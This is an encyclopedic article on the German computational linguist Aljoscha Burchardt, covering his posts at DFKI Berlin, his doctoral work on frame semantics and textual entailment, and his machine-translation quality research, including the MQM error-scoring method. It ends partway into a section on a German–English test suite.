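# Aljoscha Burchardt: computational linguist and principal researcher at DFKI Berlin

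## Career, posts and institutions

Aljoscha Burchardt is a German computational linguist who has worked at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Berlin since 2010. Specialists know him for his work on the quality of machine translation. The wider German public knows him from the Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence, on which he sat from 2018 to 2020, and from "AI – and now?", a podcast he hosts for the public broadcaster ARD. In June 2026 the Munich Center for Machine Learning counted him among the "most profound AI explainers in the country" when it announced an interview with him in its *Digdeep Podcast* (2026).

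Computational linguists study human language with computer models and build programs that process it. They may write part of German grammar in a form that a program can apply, or train a program on a large body of text so that it learns regularities by itself. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Computational Linguistics* lists uses that include analysing thousands of posts in internet forums and evaluating radio traffic to help air traffic controllers.

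Machine translation, in which a program translates text from one language into another, is one of the oldest uses of computational linguistics. Early systems applied dictionaries and rules that linguists wrote by hand. Later systems used large collections of existing translations to estimate the most likely translation. Neural networks began to replace these systems in the mid-2010s, in the middle of Burchardt's years at DFKI.

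### From Saarbrücken to Berlin

Burchardt trained at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, which has a degree course in computational linguistics. Before his doctorate he earned a Diplom, the older German counterpart of a master's. Saarland University's *References of Aljoscha Burchardt* includes the thesis, *BuGS: Tableau Machine for Language Understanding* (2002), which he wrote with a fellow student, Stephan Walter. A tableau is a procedure in logic for testing whether a set of statements can all be true together. It breaks the statements into parts, opens a new branch wherever one of them allows alternatives, and closes any branch that contains a contradiction. A branch that stays open at the end describes a situation in which every statement holds. This is useful for language understanding because the branch gives a sketch of the world that a text could be describing.

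In 2004 Burchardt and Walter published a paper on distance education in computational linguistics with Manfred Pinkal, who held the university's chair in the subject. Pinkal also supervised Burchardt's 255-page dissertation, *Modeling textual entailment with role semantic information* (2008), on how a program can judge whether a text supports a given sentence. Saarland University's *Students*, a list of the dissertations Pinkal supervised, has three for 2008, two of them on textual entailment.

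After his doctorate, Burchardt coordinated the Center of Research Excellence "E-Learning 2.0" at the Technical University of Darmstadt. "E-Learning 2.0" was then a common term for teaching with participatory web tools such as wikis and blogs. His biographies give no dates for the post, but it must fall between his 2008 dissertation and his move to Berlin in 2010. The post brought him back towards the subject of the 2004 paper, but he still published on semantics, with a journal article and a book chapter from the Saarbrücken work both appearing in 2009.

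At DFKI he turned to machine translation. The Saarland bibliography lists nine of his papers and chapters from 2011 to 2016, all on translation or its evaluation and all co-authored with the computational linguist Hans Uszkoreit. His DFKI staff page links him to three translation projects and a later project on medical decisions after kidney transplants.

On 15 October 2020 DFKI made him a Research Fellow, which is an honorary title. According to DFKI's *Research Fellows*, the centre gives it to employees for scientific achievement and success in technology transfer, using criteria modelled on the procedure for filling a W2 professorship, the middle of the three German professorial grades. The title is meant to document researchers' qualifications when they apply for senior positions in research and teaching. Burchardt marked the appointment with a lecture, "A new deal for translation quality",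 which he prepared with Arle Lommel and Vivien Macketanz.

### Titles at the Berlin laboratory

Burchardt's other titles at DFKI are harder to distinguish because some belong to a research department, some to the Berlin site, and one to a company-wide scale of pay and rank.

Burchardt's earliest title is "lab manager" of the language technology lab, which appears in Startupnight's 2018 speaker profile, *Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt*. International Literature Festival Berlin's *Aljoscha Burchardt* repeats it a year later and adds "senior researcher". *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the transcript of a September 2018 panel discussion published in FIfF-Kommunikation in 2019, has a biographical note that calls him *Leiter*, German for "head", which overstates his position. A 2019 DFKI leaflet named Professor Sebastian Möller as head of Speech and Language Technology in Berlin, and he still headed the department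 in July 2026. *Leiter* is probably a loose translation of "lab manager". The post is also distinct from that of deputy head of the department, which KI-Campus, an online learning platform, attributes to Burchardt's colleague Sven Schmeier.

Burchardt's own remarks give the size of the group and some of its work, though none of these profiles sets out a lab manager's duties. In June 2020 he said it had about 30 people, in ADDITIVE's *In Conversation with Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt, DFKI Berlin* (2020), an interview with a firm that sells marketing software to hotels. Dictation and speech output, which outsiders think of first, were the smallest part of the work. One project searched Twitter for obstacles to getting around the city. If someone wrote that the lift at Südkreuz was broken, the program had to work out which city Südkreuz was in and whether other messages from the area agreed. At the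 2018 panel he deliberately chose a duller example to show how far daily research was from talk of killer robots. Colleagues were trying to raise the precision (the share of results that are correct) of a program that finds proper names in text from perhaps 70 to 80 per cent, and student assistants had to annotate 80,000 documents by hand to do it.

Burchardt next became deputy spokesperson, in August 2019 according to ADDITIVE. The post is a management role at the Berlin site, not a press role, although the interview calls him deputy spokesperson "of the DFKI". DFKI's *Press Contact* lists Reinhard Karger as corporate spokesman and Andreas Schepers as head of communications for Berlin. In September 2024 DFKI listed Möller as "Site Spokesman" in Berlin, with Burchardt and Georg Rehm, another language technologist, as deputies. By April 2026 DFKI had changed Möller's title to "Site Director"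 and kept the same two deputies. The "Deputy Site Director" in Silbersalz Festival's *Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt* and the "Deputy Spokesperson" in KI-Campus' *Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt* are therefore almost certainly the same post under two English names.

It is less clear how much authority the post carries. DFKI's site pages list names but not duties. Berlin has several research departments, each led by its own professor. In the early 2020s there were four, covering interactive textiles, the analysis of massive data, educational technology, and speech and language. The site spokesman therefore presumably represents and coordinates the departments more than he directs them, and a deputy stands in for him. Berlin also ranks below the larger sites. As of July 2026, DFKI's *Managing Directors & Management Board* lists an executive director for each of Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen and Lower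 Saxony, but none for Berlin. Burchardt is not on the management board, whose members all head research departments.

Principal researcher is the grade above senior researcher at DFKI. Profiles from 2018 and 2019 list Burchardt as a senior researcher, and later ones list him as a principal researcher. Sheraz Ahmed, another Research Fellow, was promoted in the same order. According to DFKI, he became a senior researcher in 2015 and a principal researcher in January 2023.

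Burchardt is very likely still deputy in late 2026, though the evidence for this is a site page from April. MCML's announcement two months later gives only the title "principal researcher", but it is a two-sentence introduction to a podcast guest and also omits the Research Fellow title, so it is weak evidence that he has left the post.

### How DFKI works and who pays for it

DFKI, founded in 1988, is a non-profit limited company in which universities and private firms hold shares. It describes itself as a public-private partnership. Its shareholders in 2019 included the universities of Kaiserslautern, Bremen and Saarland, along with Volkswagen, BMW, SAP, Bosch, Google, Intel and Microsoft's German subsidiary (DFKI, 2019). State governments also have a say. In November 2025 the supervisory board met at the centre's new Berlin premises, a former boiler house on the Salzufer, and elected a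 chairman from the company Sartorius and a deputy from the science ministry of Rhineland-Palatinate (DFKI, 2025).

Burchardt told ADDITIVE that DFKI's founders wanted to improve the transfer of knowledge between university research and industry. The centre's group leaders are professors at universities near its sites, and its projects come from publicly funded programmes, often in consortia with companies, or directly from companies. He said that companies asking for "an AI project" seldom have a settled question, so the researchers first establish what the project is about, what data exist and whether the data are usable. Once they know this, they can define the three things he considered necessary: a goal set by people, data, and quality measures that show whether the result works. He added that many clients do not realise they must first tidy up their existing processes.

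The work stops at what Burchardt called a research prototype or proof of concept. Customers, partners or spin-offs then turn it into a product and handle the legal work and certificates. Feiyu Xu, a language technologist in the Berlin group, co-founded one such spin-off, Yocoy Technologies, which makes language and travel guides as mobile apps. In August 2026, *How AI orients to the real world*, an issue of DFKI's magazine, described the centre's output as "product functions, prototypes, and patentable solutions". This goes slightly further than Burchardt's description but is compatible with it, since a function is not yet a product.

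His accounts of DFKI's funding differ more. At the panel in 2018 he said that DFKI received no base funding, the standing public grant on which many research institutes rely, and had to win all its money from grant programmes and industry contracts. In 2020 he said that public money did not cover the full cost of the centre's work, so DFKI had to contribute a share of its own. It could make enough profit on commercial contracts to cover that share, but no more. If it expected a larger profit, it had to set up a separate company, which he said had happened 90 times in 30 years.

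DFKI's own short summary of its funding, as public sources and industrial development contracts, is consistent with both descriptions. The unqualified statement of 2018 is now dated, however. DFKI's *Successful evaluation* (2022) announced in December 2022 that the federal and state governments would support the centre's development with up to 22 million euros a year for seven years, including up to 11 million a year from the federal research ministry. An international commission had first examined the whole centre and its results over the previous seven years. Because the money follows a review of the institution rather than a bid for a single project, it is close to base funding, whatever its legal name. DFKI still needs grants and contracts, since even the maximum would have covered only about a third of its 2020 budget of about 64.6 million euros. The centre has also grown since then,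 from 800 professional staff in 2020 to about 930 by 2024, according to DFKI.

DFKI depends on outside money, and Burchardt said on a panel in 2018 that the rules for public grants bar it from paying staff more than comparable ministry officials earn. He said that Silicon Valley traded leading AI researchers like football stars, while DFKI could offer a junior researcher the salary of a primary school teacher. Karen Ullrich, a doctoral student in Amsterdam who was also on the panel, said that large companies paid her colleagues five to ten times as much as the university did. The moderator, the computer scientist Constanze Kurz, was worried that much of the outside money for European research comes from American technology companies, and she included DFKI in her remarks about dependence on such funding. Burchardt said the centre did set some limits on the work it accepted. It had resolved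 to do no research for waging war, though work on clearing up and rescue afterwards might be acceptable.

### Outside affiliations

Burchardt has been deputy chairman of the Berliner Wissenschaftliche Gesellschaft (Berlin Scientific Society) since at least 2018, when Startupnight's profile listed him in the post. He still held it in 2025, according to Berlin Science Week's *Aljoscha Burchardt*. Neither source gives the year he started.

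His link with the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital technology and society, was shorter. He became a senior research fellow there in November 2018, in a research group on "Quantification and Social Regulation", and the institute's page *Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt* now lists him among its former fellows. The fellowship lasted at least about two years, since DFKI still mentioned it in the present tense when it made him a Research Fellow in autumn 2020. Silbersalz Festival's profile also mentions the fellowship in the present tense but his time on the Bundestag commission in the past tense, which would mean the fellowship continued beyond October 2020, unless the organisers copied an old biography.

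## Modelling sentence meaning at Saarland University

Burchardt's research in Saarbrücken dealt with how a program can recognise that two sentences describe the same situation in different words. The abstract of his dissertation gives the example of "Ghosts scare John" and "John is scared by ghosts". A program that compares grammatical subjects would treat these sentences as different, because the subject is "ghosts" in the first and "John" in the second. A program that only compares words would treat them as nearly identical, but it would do the same with "BMW has bought Rover" and "BMW was bought by Rover", which describe different deals.

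### Frames and roles

Frame semantics, a theory developed by the American linguist Charles Fillmore, handles such pairs by describing the situation they express. A frame is a typical situation together with the roles of its participants. The verb "scare" evokes a frame in which something provokes an emotion in someone. In FrameNet, the database of English frames built at Berkeley, the cause of the emotion is called the Stimulus and the person who feels it the Experiencer. The passive moves John to the front of the sentence, but he is still the Experiencer and the ghosts are still the Stimulus, so both sentences get the same analysis.

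The method also works across parts of speech. The verb "buy" and the noun "purchase" evoke the same frame, Commerce_buy, whose main roles are buyer and goods, so "BMW's purchase of Rover" gets the same frame and roles as "BMW bought Rover". This is why Burchardt preferred FrameNet to its main rival, PropBank. PropBank numbers the roles separately for each verb. Role 0 is the buyer for "buy" but the seller for "sell", so the numbers are little help in comparing sentences with different verbs. In 2008 FrameNet had more than 800 frames and about 135,000 annotated example sentences, but it was far from complete.

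The aim of SALSA was to apply this theory to German. Manfred Pinkal, Burchardt's doctoral supervisor, led the project with funding from the German Research Foundation. The team added frames and roles by hand to TIGER, a collection of German newspaper sentences labelled with their grammatical structure, and developed programs to do the same automatically. The annotators found no suitable frame in FrameNet for about a third of the verbs they came across. Burchardt attributed this mostly to gaps in FrameNet rather than to differences between English and German.

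He was first author of two papers from 2006, one on the corpus and one on SALTO, the program annotators used to attach frames and roles to sentences. SALTO could also display automatically produced analyses. Both papers have the same six authors, so it is hard to isolate his own share of the work.

### Textual entailment

Burchardt's dissertation tested whether frames help with the practical task of recognising textual entailment. Here, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer the hypothesis from it. In one pair from the RTE challenges, the text "Everest summiter David Hiddleston has passed away in an avalanche of Mt. Tasman" entails the hypothesis "A person died in an avalanche". Frames suit this example well because "pass away" and "die" both evoke the frame Death, with an avalanche as the cause.

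Logical entailment is stricter. A set of statements logically entails another statement if that statement is true in every possible situation where the whole set is true. The tableau procedure from Burchardt's Diplom thesis can test this by checking whether the text and the negation of the hypothesis can both be true. If they cannot, the text entails the hypothesis. But the program first has to translate both sentences into logic, and it needs extra rules for anything the reader takes for granted. For the Hiddleston pair, it needs one rule that whoever passes away dies and another that Everest summiters are people.

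Even with such rules, the two notions differ. One text reports a conviction for the murder of Shapour Bakhtiar, whose body was discovered in August 1991. Most readers infer that he died in 1991, and this counts as entailment in the challenge, although logically he could have died earlier. Conversely, another text reports an Iraqi diplomat's announcement that bombing had killed or injured thousands, while in the hypothesis he announces that it *could* kill or injure thousands. The organisers marked this pair as false, although the inference is logically sound if one ignores who is reporting it, since what has happened is possible. Burchardt and his colleagues discussed ten pairs in a reading circle and found it fairly easy to agree on whether entailment held, but often hard to agree on why.

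The task was attractive because an entailment test could catch mistakes that search programs made. For example, a program asked how many people live in Slovenia might find "The capital of Slovenia is Ljubljana, with 270,000 inhabitants" and answer 270,000, because the sentence contains the right words even though it does not entail that answer.

The organisers of the RTE challenges drew their pairs from four such applications: question answering, document retrieval, information extraction (filling a table of facts from texts) and summarisation. In the second and third challenges, each team received 800 pairs with answers for development and had to judge 800 new ones. Half of the pairs were true, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The data were cleaner than ordinary text. For the second challenge, the organisers discarded 18.2 per cent of the original pairs because the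 judges disagreed on them, and a further 25.5 per cent because they were too controversial, difficult or repetitive.

### How the SALSA RTE system worked

Burchardt developed his system with Anette Frank, who also examined the dissertation. Their paper *Approaching Textual Entailment with LFG and FrameNet Frames* presented an early version as a baseline for others to build on. Nils Reiter and Stefan Thater joined them for the version entered in the third challenge.

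The system first analysed the text and the hypothesis separately. A program called a parser identified each verb's subject and object, and details such as tense. It used Lexical Functional Grammar, a theory that represents these relations separately from word order. Shalmaneser, a program by Katrin Erk and Sebastian Padó, then assigned frames and roles. It was trained on FrameNet's example sentences, and its main weakness was that it could not handle words without training examples. In a trial on 574 sentences from the first challenge, averaging 16 words each, it found only 2.7 frames per sentence.

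The Detour system, which Burchardt, Erk and Frank first described in 2005, filled some of these gaps. It used WordNet, a much larger dictionary database that links words with the same meaning and places narrower terms under broader ones. The dissertation's example is "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand". FrameNet did not list "bury", but it did list related words such as "lay", "put" and "place". The Detour collected the synonyms and broader terms of "bury", added their opposites, and looked up every frame that these words could evoke. It then gave each candidate frame F a weight:

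weight(F) = (1/n) × sum of 1/(d² × s)

Here n is the number of related words that evoke F, and the sum runs over those words. For each word, d is its distance from the original word in WordNet and s is the number of frames it can evoke. A closely related word therefore counts for more than a distant one, and a word with only one frame counts for more than a vague word such as "go", which FrameNet listed under three. For "bury", the frame Placing scored well above Attack, which "set" and "lay" can also evoke.

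Burchardt tested the Detour on roughly 80,000 annotated examples from FrameNet by treating the word in question as if FrameNet did not list it. The program proposed at least one frame in 87 per cent of cases, and the correct frame was among its proposals in 45 per cent. Many of the wrong frames were close to the correct one. For example, the program often proposed Intentionally_create or Building for words in the frame Manufacturing. He could not say how close they were, because nobody had a formal measure of the distance between two frames. He mentioned this problem again when explaining the system's final results.

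The system then combined the results into one graph for the text and one for the hypothesis. Each graph had linked layers for grammar, frames and general concepts. About 45 handwritten rules added information that the other programs had missed. For example, they marked personal names as referring to people and labelled anything that a sentence presented as necessary, possible or denied.

The system compared the two graphs by matching points that had the same word, the same frame, or words or frames linked closely enough in WordNet or FrameNet. It matched a connection between two points, such as "subject of", only if the points at both ends matched, except that roles could match even if their fillers differed. It discarded matches between something that had happened and something merely possible. The remaining matches formed a third graph, which recorded how much of the hypothesis the text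 covered.

In one pair, an earthquake "has hit" the coast of Hokkaido in the text and "occurred" there in the hypothesis. The verbs have different frames, Impact and Event, but the Detour linked them and the system accepted the pair.

In the last, statistical stage, the system computed 42 features from the three graphs. Most were counts and ratios, such as the share of the hypothesis's frames that had a match in the text. A classifier had learned from the development pairs which combinations of values went with entailment, and it classified each new pair accordingly.

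### Results in the challenges

The system finished in the middle of the field both times. Each team could enter two versions, and the dissertation gives these accuracies in per cent:

| Challenge and run | Overall | Information extraction | Document retrieval | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, run 1 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 59.5 | 54.5 | 72.5 |
| Second, run 2 | 57.8 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 67.0 |
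| Third, run 1 | 62.5 | 51.0 | 68.0 | 74.0 | 57.0 |
| Third, run 2 | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 59.0 |

Systems in the third challenge averaged about 60 per cent, and the best reached 80. On information extraction, Burchardt's system did no better than guessing. Its best task changed from summarisation to question answering between the two challenges, which suggests that the results depended heavily on the particular pairs.

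The system accepted too many hypotheses. On the test pairs of the second challenge, it wrongly accepted 29.5 per cent of all pairs and wrongly rejected 12.75 per cent. Burchardt explained that most of the features measured similarity and very few measured difference. According to one text, Singapore, a country of 4.4 million inhabitants, had hanged some 420 people since 1991. The system accepted the hypothesis that Singapore had executed 4.4 million people, because it found all the parts in the text and did not check whether they belonged together. The labels for possibility and negation did measure difference, and they were effective. They contributed to 27 per cent of the correct rejections, although only 11.9 per cent of the sentences contained such expressions.

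A comparison with a much simpler program was more damaging. This program only counted how many of the hypothesis's nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs also occurred in the text. In *A Semantic Approach To Textual Entailment*, Burchardt, Reiter and colleagues (2007) trained and tested both approaches on different sets of pairs. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four of their combinations. The "selected features" are three that had proved the most reliable, and they used frames only indirectly.

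| Training pairs | Test pairs | All features | Selected features | Selected features and word overlap | Word overlap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second challenge, development | Third, development | 57.9 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Second, development and test | Third, development | 58.5 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| Third, development | Second, test | 56.6 | 58.8 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Second and third, development | Second, test | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 | 58.5 |

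Word overlap usually matched or beat the full linguistic analysis. It did worse where true and false pairs had similar amounts of overlap, as in the test set of the second challenge, so part of its success came from how the organisers had built the pairs.

The 2007 paper gives the small amount of training data as the reason, and results from the American company LCC, whose team won the second challenge, support this. The team collected about 200,000 additional pairs, mostly automatically. Its accuracy rose from 65 per cent with the official development pairs alone to 75 per cent with all the extra material. But more data would not have shown whether the frames themselves were useful, because the program that assigned them made many mistakes.

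### The hand-annotated test

Burchardt and Pennacchiotti (2008) therefore presented FATE, a version of the second challenge's 800 test pairs with frames and roles added by hand rather than by the program. The annotators marked only words that mattered to the situation described. In a sentence about hostages in a Brazilian prison, for instance, they gave a frame to "hostage" but not to "jungle". With FATE, Burchardt could separately examine three possible causes of the weak results: gaps in FrameNet, errors in the automatic analysis, and a poor method of comparing frames.

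Gaps in FrameNet seemed at first to be the smallest problem, because existing frames described 92 per cent of the relevant words. The automatic analysis was still far from the human one. But Burchardt found that counting matches between frames and roles contributed little to the decision, even when people had assigned them. He concluded that the most important shortcoming was the lack of a measure of similarity between frames.

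For example, if the first Barbie doll sold for $3, then it cost 3 dollars, but a program that looks for identical frames finds no match, because "sold" evokes Commerce_sell and "cost" evokes Expensiveness. FrameNet connects the two frames through a chain of several relations of different kinds, but no program could tell which chains indicate similar meaning. Around 40 per cent of the frames also had no place in FrameNet's inheritance hierarchy, which links specific frames to more general ones.

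The following year, Burchardt, Pennacchiotti and colleagues (2009) took a more favourable view of frames in the journal article *Assessing the impact of frame semantics on textual entailment*, describing them as a useful resource for the task. They attributed the mixed results of existing systems both to errors in automatic analysis and to insufficient modelling of what frames contain. According to Ruppenhofer and Pinkal (2011), in *Folding FrameNet*, the article found that frames assigned by people distinguished true from false pairs significantly better than word overlap did, but that errors by the automatic parser cancelled this gain.

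The two accounts can be reconciled. Ruppenhofer and Pinkal repeated part of the experiment and measured what share of the hypothesis's frames also occurred in the text. The average was 57.1 per cent for true pairs and 45.9 per cent for false ones, a gap of 11.2 points, compared with 7.6 points for words. Frames therefore carried extra information, as the article found. But the averages are so close that any cutoff must misclassify many pairs, which fits the dissertation's conclusion that counting matches adds little to the decision.

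Their study also casts doubt on the figure of 92 per cent. The FATE annotators could use any frame that fitted a word's meaning, even if FrameNet did not list the word under that frame. Only 34 per cent of the annotated cases involved a word that FrameNet both listed under the right frame and illustrated with examples, and Shalmaneser could handle only these. It chose the right frame for about 86 per cent of them, whereas in the 2009 article's test on all cases only 35 per cent of its frames were correct. Much of the apparent parser error was therefore due to gaps in FrameNet. In this smaller group, even frames assigned by people had no advantage over words, so their advantage across all cases must have come largely from words that the parser could not handle.

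Ruppenhofer and Pinkal also tried a crude version of the remedy the dissertation called for. They merged closely related frames so that a program would treat them as identical. The gap between true and false pairs shrank from 11.2 to 8.5 points, because false pairs gained more matches than true ones. Some of these false matches were predictable. "Cut" and "rise" can share a frame, for example, but a text about cutting the number of unplanned pregnancies does not entail that the number will rise. Ruppenhofer and Pinkal still thought merging frames was useful, provided that other parts of a system handled negation, opposites and sentence structure. Burchardt's system already accepted false pairs readily, so a similarity measure alone would probably not have fixed it either.

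Neural language models later took over the task, now usually called natural language inference. In 2015 researchers at Stanford released about 570,000 sentence pairs written by crowd workers, several hundred times as many as Burchardt had for training. A few years later, models first trained on large amounts of ordinary text overtook systems built on hand-made dictionaries. These models represent words and sentences as lists of numbers, which gives a graded measure of similarity without frames. Today's large language models can judge a pair such as the one about the Barbie doll from a plain instruction.

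## Research at DFKI: translation quality, medicine and chatbots

When Burchardt moved to Berlin in 2010, researchers usually evaluated machine translation with BLEU, a program that scores a system's output from 0 to 100 by counting the words and short runs of words it shares with a human translation of the same text. Burchardt compared such measures with what professional translators need. He told ADDITIVE in 2020 that he had found a large discrepancy, because the research had largely bypassed the market.

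One problem with BLEU is that most sentences have several good translations. In a 2016 paper, *Towards a Systematic and Human-Informed Paradigm for High-Quality Machine Translation*, Burchardt, Harris and colleagues reported an internal test on 1,000 Chinese sentences, each translated into English by 11 experts. One online system averaged only 18.11, and its score varied by up to 7.64 points depending on which expert's translation served as the reference. With all 11 translations as references, it scored 53.42. They also pointed out that the biggest gains in BLEU often came from sentences that remained unintelligible.

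A translator who corrects machine output can group its sentences as perfect, worth correcting, or so bad that it is quicker to start again. Burchardt and his co-authors wanted researchers to measure progress by how many sentences moved into the better groups. This meant paying translators or linguists to inspect the output during development, which costs far more than running BLEU.

### Three translation projects

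Burchardt managed taraXÜ, a project with the companies Acrolinx, Euroscript and Yocoy. According to DFKI's *taraXÜ*, the project aimed to choose the best result from several kinds of translation system, since they tended to make different errors. In *Hybrid Machine Translation for German in taraXÜ*, Burchardt, Federmann and Uszkoreit (2011) gave the example of a sentence about Obama receiving a "prestigious award". A system with handwritten rules produced a complete German sentence but translated "award" as *Belohnung*, a reward for a good deed. A statistical system found the right word, *Preis*, but got the grammar wrong.

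Which translation is best also depends on who will use it. For another sentence, the statistical system's version was easier to understand, so it suited someone who only wanted the gist. The rule-based version was almost unreadable because the system had mistranslated "right after", but a translator could turn it into good German with a few changes.

In a pilot study, translation companies ranked the output of four systems. The average ranks, with 1 as the best possible, were:

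| System | Type | All texts | News | OpenOffice manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Online translation service | 1.86 | 2.69 | 1.56 |
| Lucy | Rule-based | 2.00 | 2.52 | 1.72 |
| Moses | Statistical | 2.38 | 2.59 | 2.77 |
| Trados | Store of earlier translations | 3.74 | 2.21 | 3.95 |

The order of the systems changed with the type of text, which supported the idea of choosing between them. But these were early results, and the researchers wanted to investigate Trados' surprisingly good result on news. They were also still developing the selection program.

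Burchardt also managed QTLaunchPad, an EU-funded project that ran from July 2012 to June 2014. Hans Uszkoreit coordinated it, and the other partners were in Dublin, Sheffield and Athens. DFKI's *QTLaunchPad* describes it as preparation for a larger research programme on translations good enough to publish. The partners developed a shared quality measure, MQM, and collected examples of typical errors. According to QTLaunchPad's *Publishable Summary* (2014), the Sheffield team also wrote software that estimates the quality of a translation without comparing it to a human version. The organisers of WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation, used the software as their baseline in 2013 and 2014.

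QTLeap, which the University of Lisbon coordinated from November 2013 to October 2016, was closer to Burchardt's work in Saarbrücken. Statistical translation systems worked mostly with the words of a text. The QTLeap partners also wanted to analyse its meaning, since languages should differ less at that level. DFKI's *QTLeap* lists combining systems, evaluating translations and analysing language in depth as the centre's contributions.

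For the project's evaluation, Burchardt, Gaudio and Branco tested whether better translation made a technical support service more useful (*Evaluating Machine Translation in a Usage Scenario*, 2016). The test material, in eight languages, came from real chats between users and a technician. By the time the project ended, neural systems were replacing the statistical ones it was meant to improve.

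### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

MQM is the best-known result of these projects. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, describe themselves as its "primary developers". Arle Lommel, the first author of the main papers, had previously worked for the Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA), whose error list was one of MQM's models. Burchardt was one of five editors of a 2018 draft of the error types, published by W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*. The papers do not list individual contributions.

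Translation companies counted errors before MQM. LISA's list had 25 types of error, and a list for car service manuals had seven. Companies used these lists for all kinds of text and changed them to suit each job, so a translation that scored 99 per cent on one version might score 93 on another. MQM instead has a common catalogue of errors, from which users choose the types that matter for each job. The developers drew it up by comparing more than 20 existing measures. In November 2013 it had 108 types, but the developers expected most users to need no more than 12.

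The 2013 version had five main categories, and the current one has seven:

| Category | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The translator leaves out "not" in a safety instruction |
| Terminology | A reference manual has "PC" in one sentence and "computer" in the next |
| Linguistic conventions | "They was expecting a report" |
| Style | So many embedded clauses that the text is hard to follow |
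| Locale conventions | A form in Hindi requires a house number, which many Indian addresses lack |
| Audience appropriateness | A German manual describes an earth wire as bare copper, as in the United States, although German ones are green and yellow |
| Design and markup | A book title should be in italics but is not |

The earth wire example comes from Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*. The translation is accurate, but the manual is still wrong for German readers. The three researchers wanted to record such problems without automatically blaming the translator. Whether something is an error also depends on the job. Leaving words out is normal in subtitles, and a newspaper article can alternate between "PC" and "computer".

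#### How the score works

The evaluator marks each error and gives it a category and a severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, define four levels:

- Neutral (0 points): a matter of preference, or an error that is not the translator's fault.
- Minor (1 point): an error with limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
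- Major (5 points): an error that seriously affects the text's use or meaning, or that appears in a prominent place.
- Critical (25 points): an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or could cause serious harm.

Users can change these weights and also give some categories more weight. A law firm, for example, might count accuracy errors double. The numbers are conventions. In 2013 a critical error counted for only 10 points, and the developers said they had not yet established whether their weights were generally valid.

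The simplest score subtracts the number of penalty points per 100 words from 100:

raw score = 100 − 100 × penalty points / number of words

Almost every usable translation scores close to 100 on this scale. A client might reject a legal text below 99.5 but accept a technical help page at 97.2. The newer formula therefore takes account of how many points the client will tolerate:

calibrated score = 100 − P × (100 − pass mark) / T

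P is the number of penalty points per 1,000 words, and T is the highest number the client will accept. Suppose the pass mark is 85 and a text has 5 points per 1,000 words. If the client accepts up to 5, as for the legal text, it scores 85 and just passes. If the client accepts up to 28, as for the help page, it scores about 97.

#### A short example

An online tutorial applies the method to five lines of French about European electoral law. The French text and its English translation appear in *A Concrete Example*, and the evaluator found six errors:

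| English translation | Problem | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "November 11th, 2015" | The project's style guide requires "11 November 2015" | Minor | 1 |
| "the reform of the laws" | The word "electoral" is missing | Major | 5 |
| "Several principles were retained" | *Retenus* means "included" here | Major | 5 |
| "proportional representation; using a list system" | The semicolon should be a comma | Minor | 1 |
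| "prohibiting the cumulation of any national office" | The wording follows the French too literally | Major | 5 |
| "draw up constituencies" | "Establish" would be clearer | Minor | 1 |

The total is 18 points. *Putting the Concrete Example Together* (2025) assumes a text of 1,300 words, which gives 13.8 points per 1,000 words and a raw score of 98.6. The calibrated score is about 96.5, well above the pass mark of 90. Together, these figures imply that the client would accept about 40 points per 1,000 words.

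However, the five lines have only about 70 words. If they were the whole text, the same formula would give a score of about 36, and the translation would clearly fail. The tutorial uses the passage only to show the method and warns that a real evaluation needs a much longer sample.

#### Where evaluators disagree

Longer samples are also necessary because experts disagree about individual errors. Research led by Lommel in 2014 found that they differed on which words an error covered, which category it belonged to and how severe it was. Lommel and his co-authors thought this disagreement came from the nature of language rather than poor training. English, for instance, does not mark levels of politeness as Korean does, so two competent reviewers may disagree about which level a Korean translation should use. In an informal survey, language professionals also disagreed about whether translation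 includes adapting a contract to another country's law.

Such differences matter less over a longer text. Lommel and colleagues recommend more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, for a stable score, and advise against using the usual formula below 250 words. The formula can also be too lenient on very long samples. One large buyer of translations would fail a single page for one major mistranslation and seven pages for three or four, but the formula would allow seven mistranslations in seven pages. Lommel and colleagues therefore added a version that becomes stricter as the sample gets longer.

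#### Use in 2025 and 2026

The organisers of WMT made MQM their official method of human evaluation in 2021, but it is slow and requires experts. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, ESA. Annotators still mark individual errors, as in MQM, but do not sort them into categories. They then score the translation from 0 to 100. By 2025 the WMT organisers used ESA for all but two of the language pairs they evaluated by hand, and kept MQM for those two (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

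The categories are still useful to people who need to know what kind of mistakes a system makes. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts used MQM to assess 60 AI translations of texts by the Greek physician Galen. They discussed every passage until they agreed, which avoids differing judgements but takes a lot of time. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a shorter list of MQM categories to find translation errors in the tests that developers use to compare language models.

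AI models can now do much of the error marking too. In 2024 Lommel and his co-authors argued that automatic scores for single sentences were too unreliable to be meaningful. But *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents a language-model evaluator that finds errors as well as human experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. This removes much of the practical objection to MQM, though clients still have to decide which errors matter.

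### The German–English test suite

MQM shows which errors occur in a particular text, but a difficult construction may be rare or absent there. Burchardt and his colleagues therefore also built a test suite in which each sentence tests one grammatical phenomenon or kind of ambiguity.

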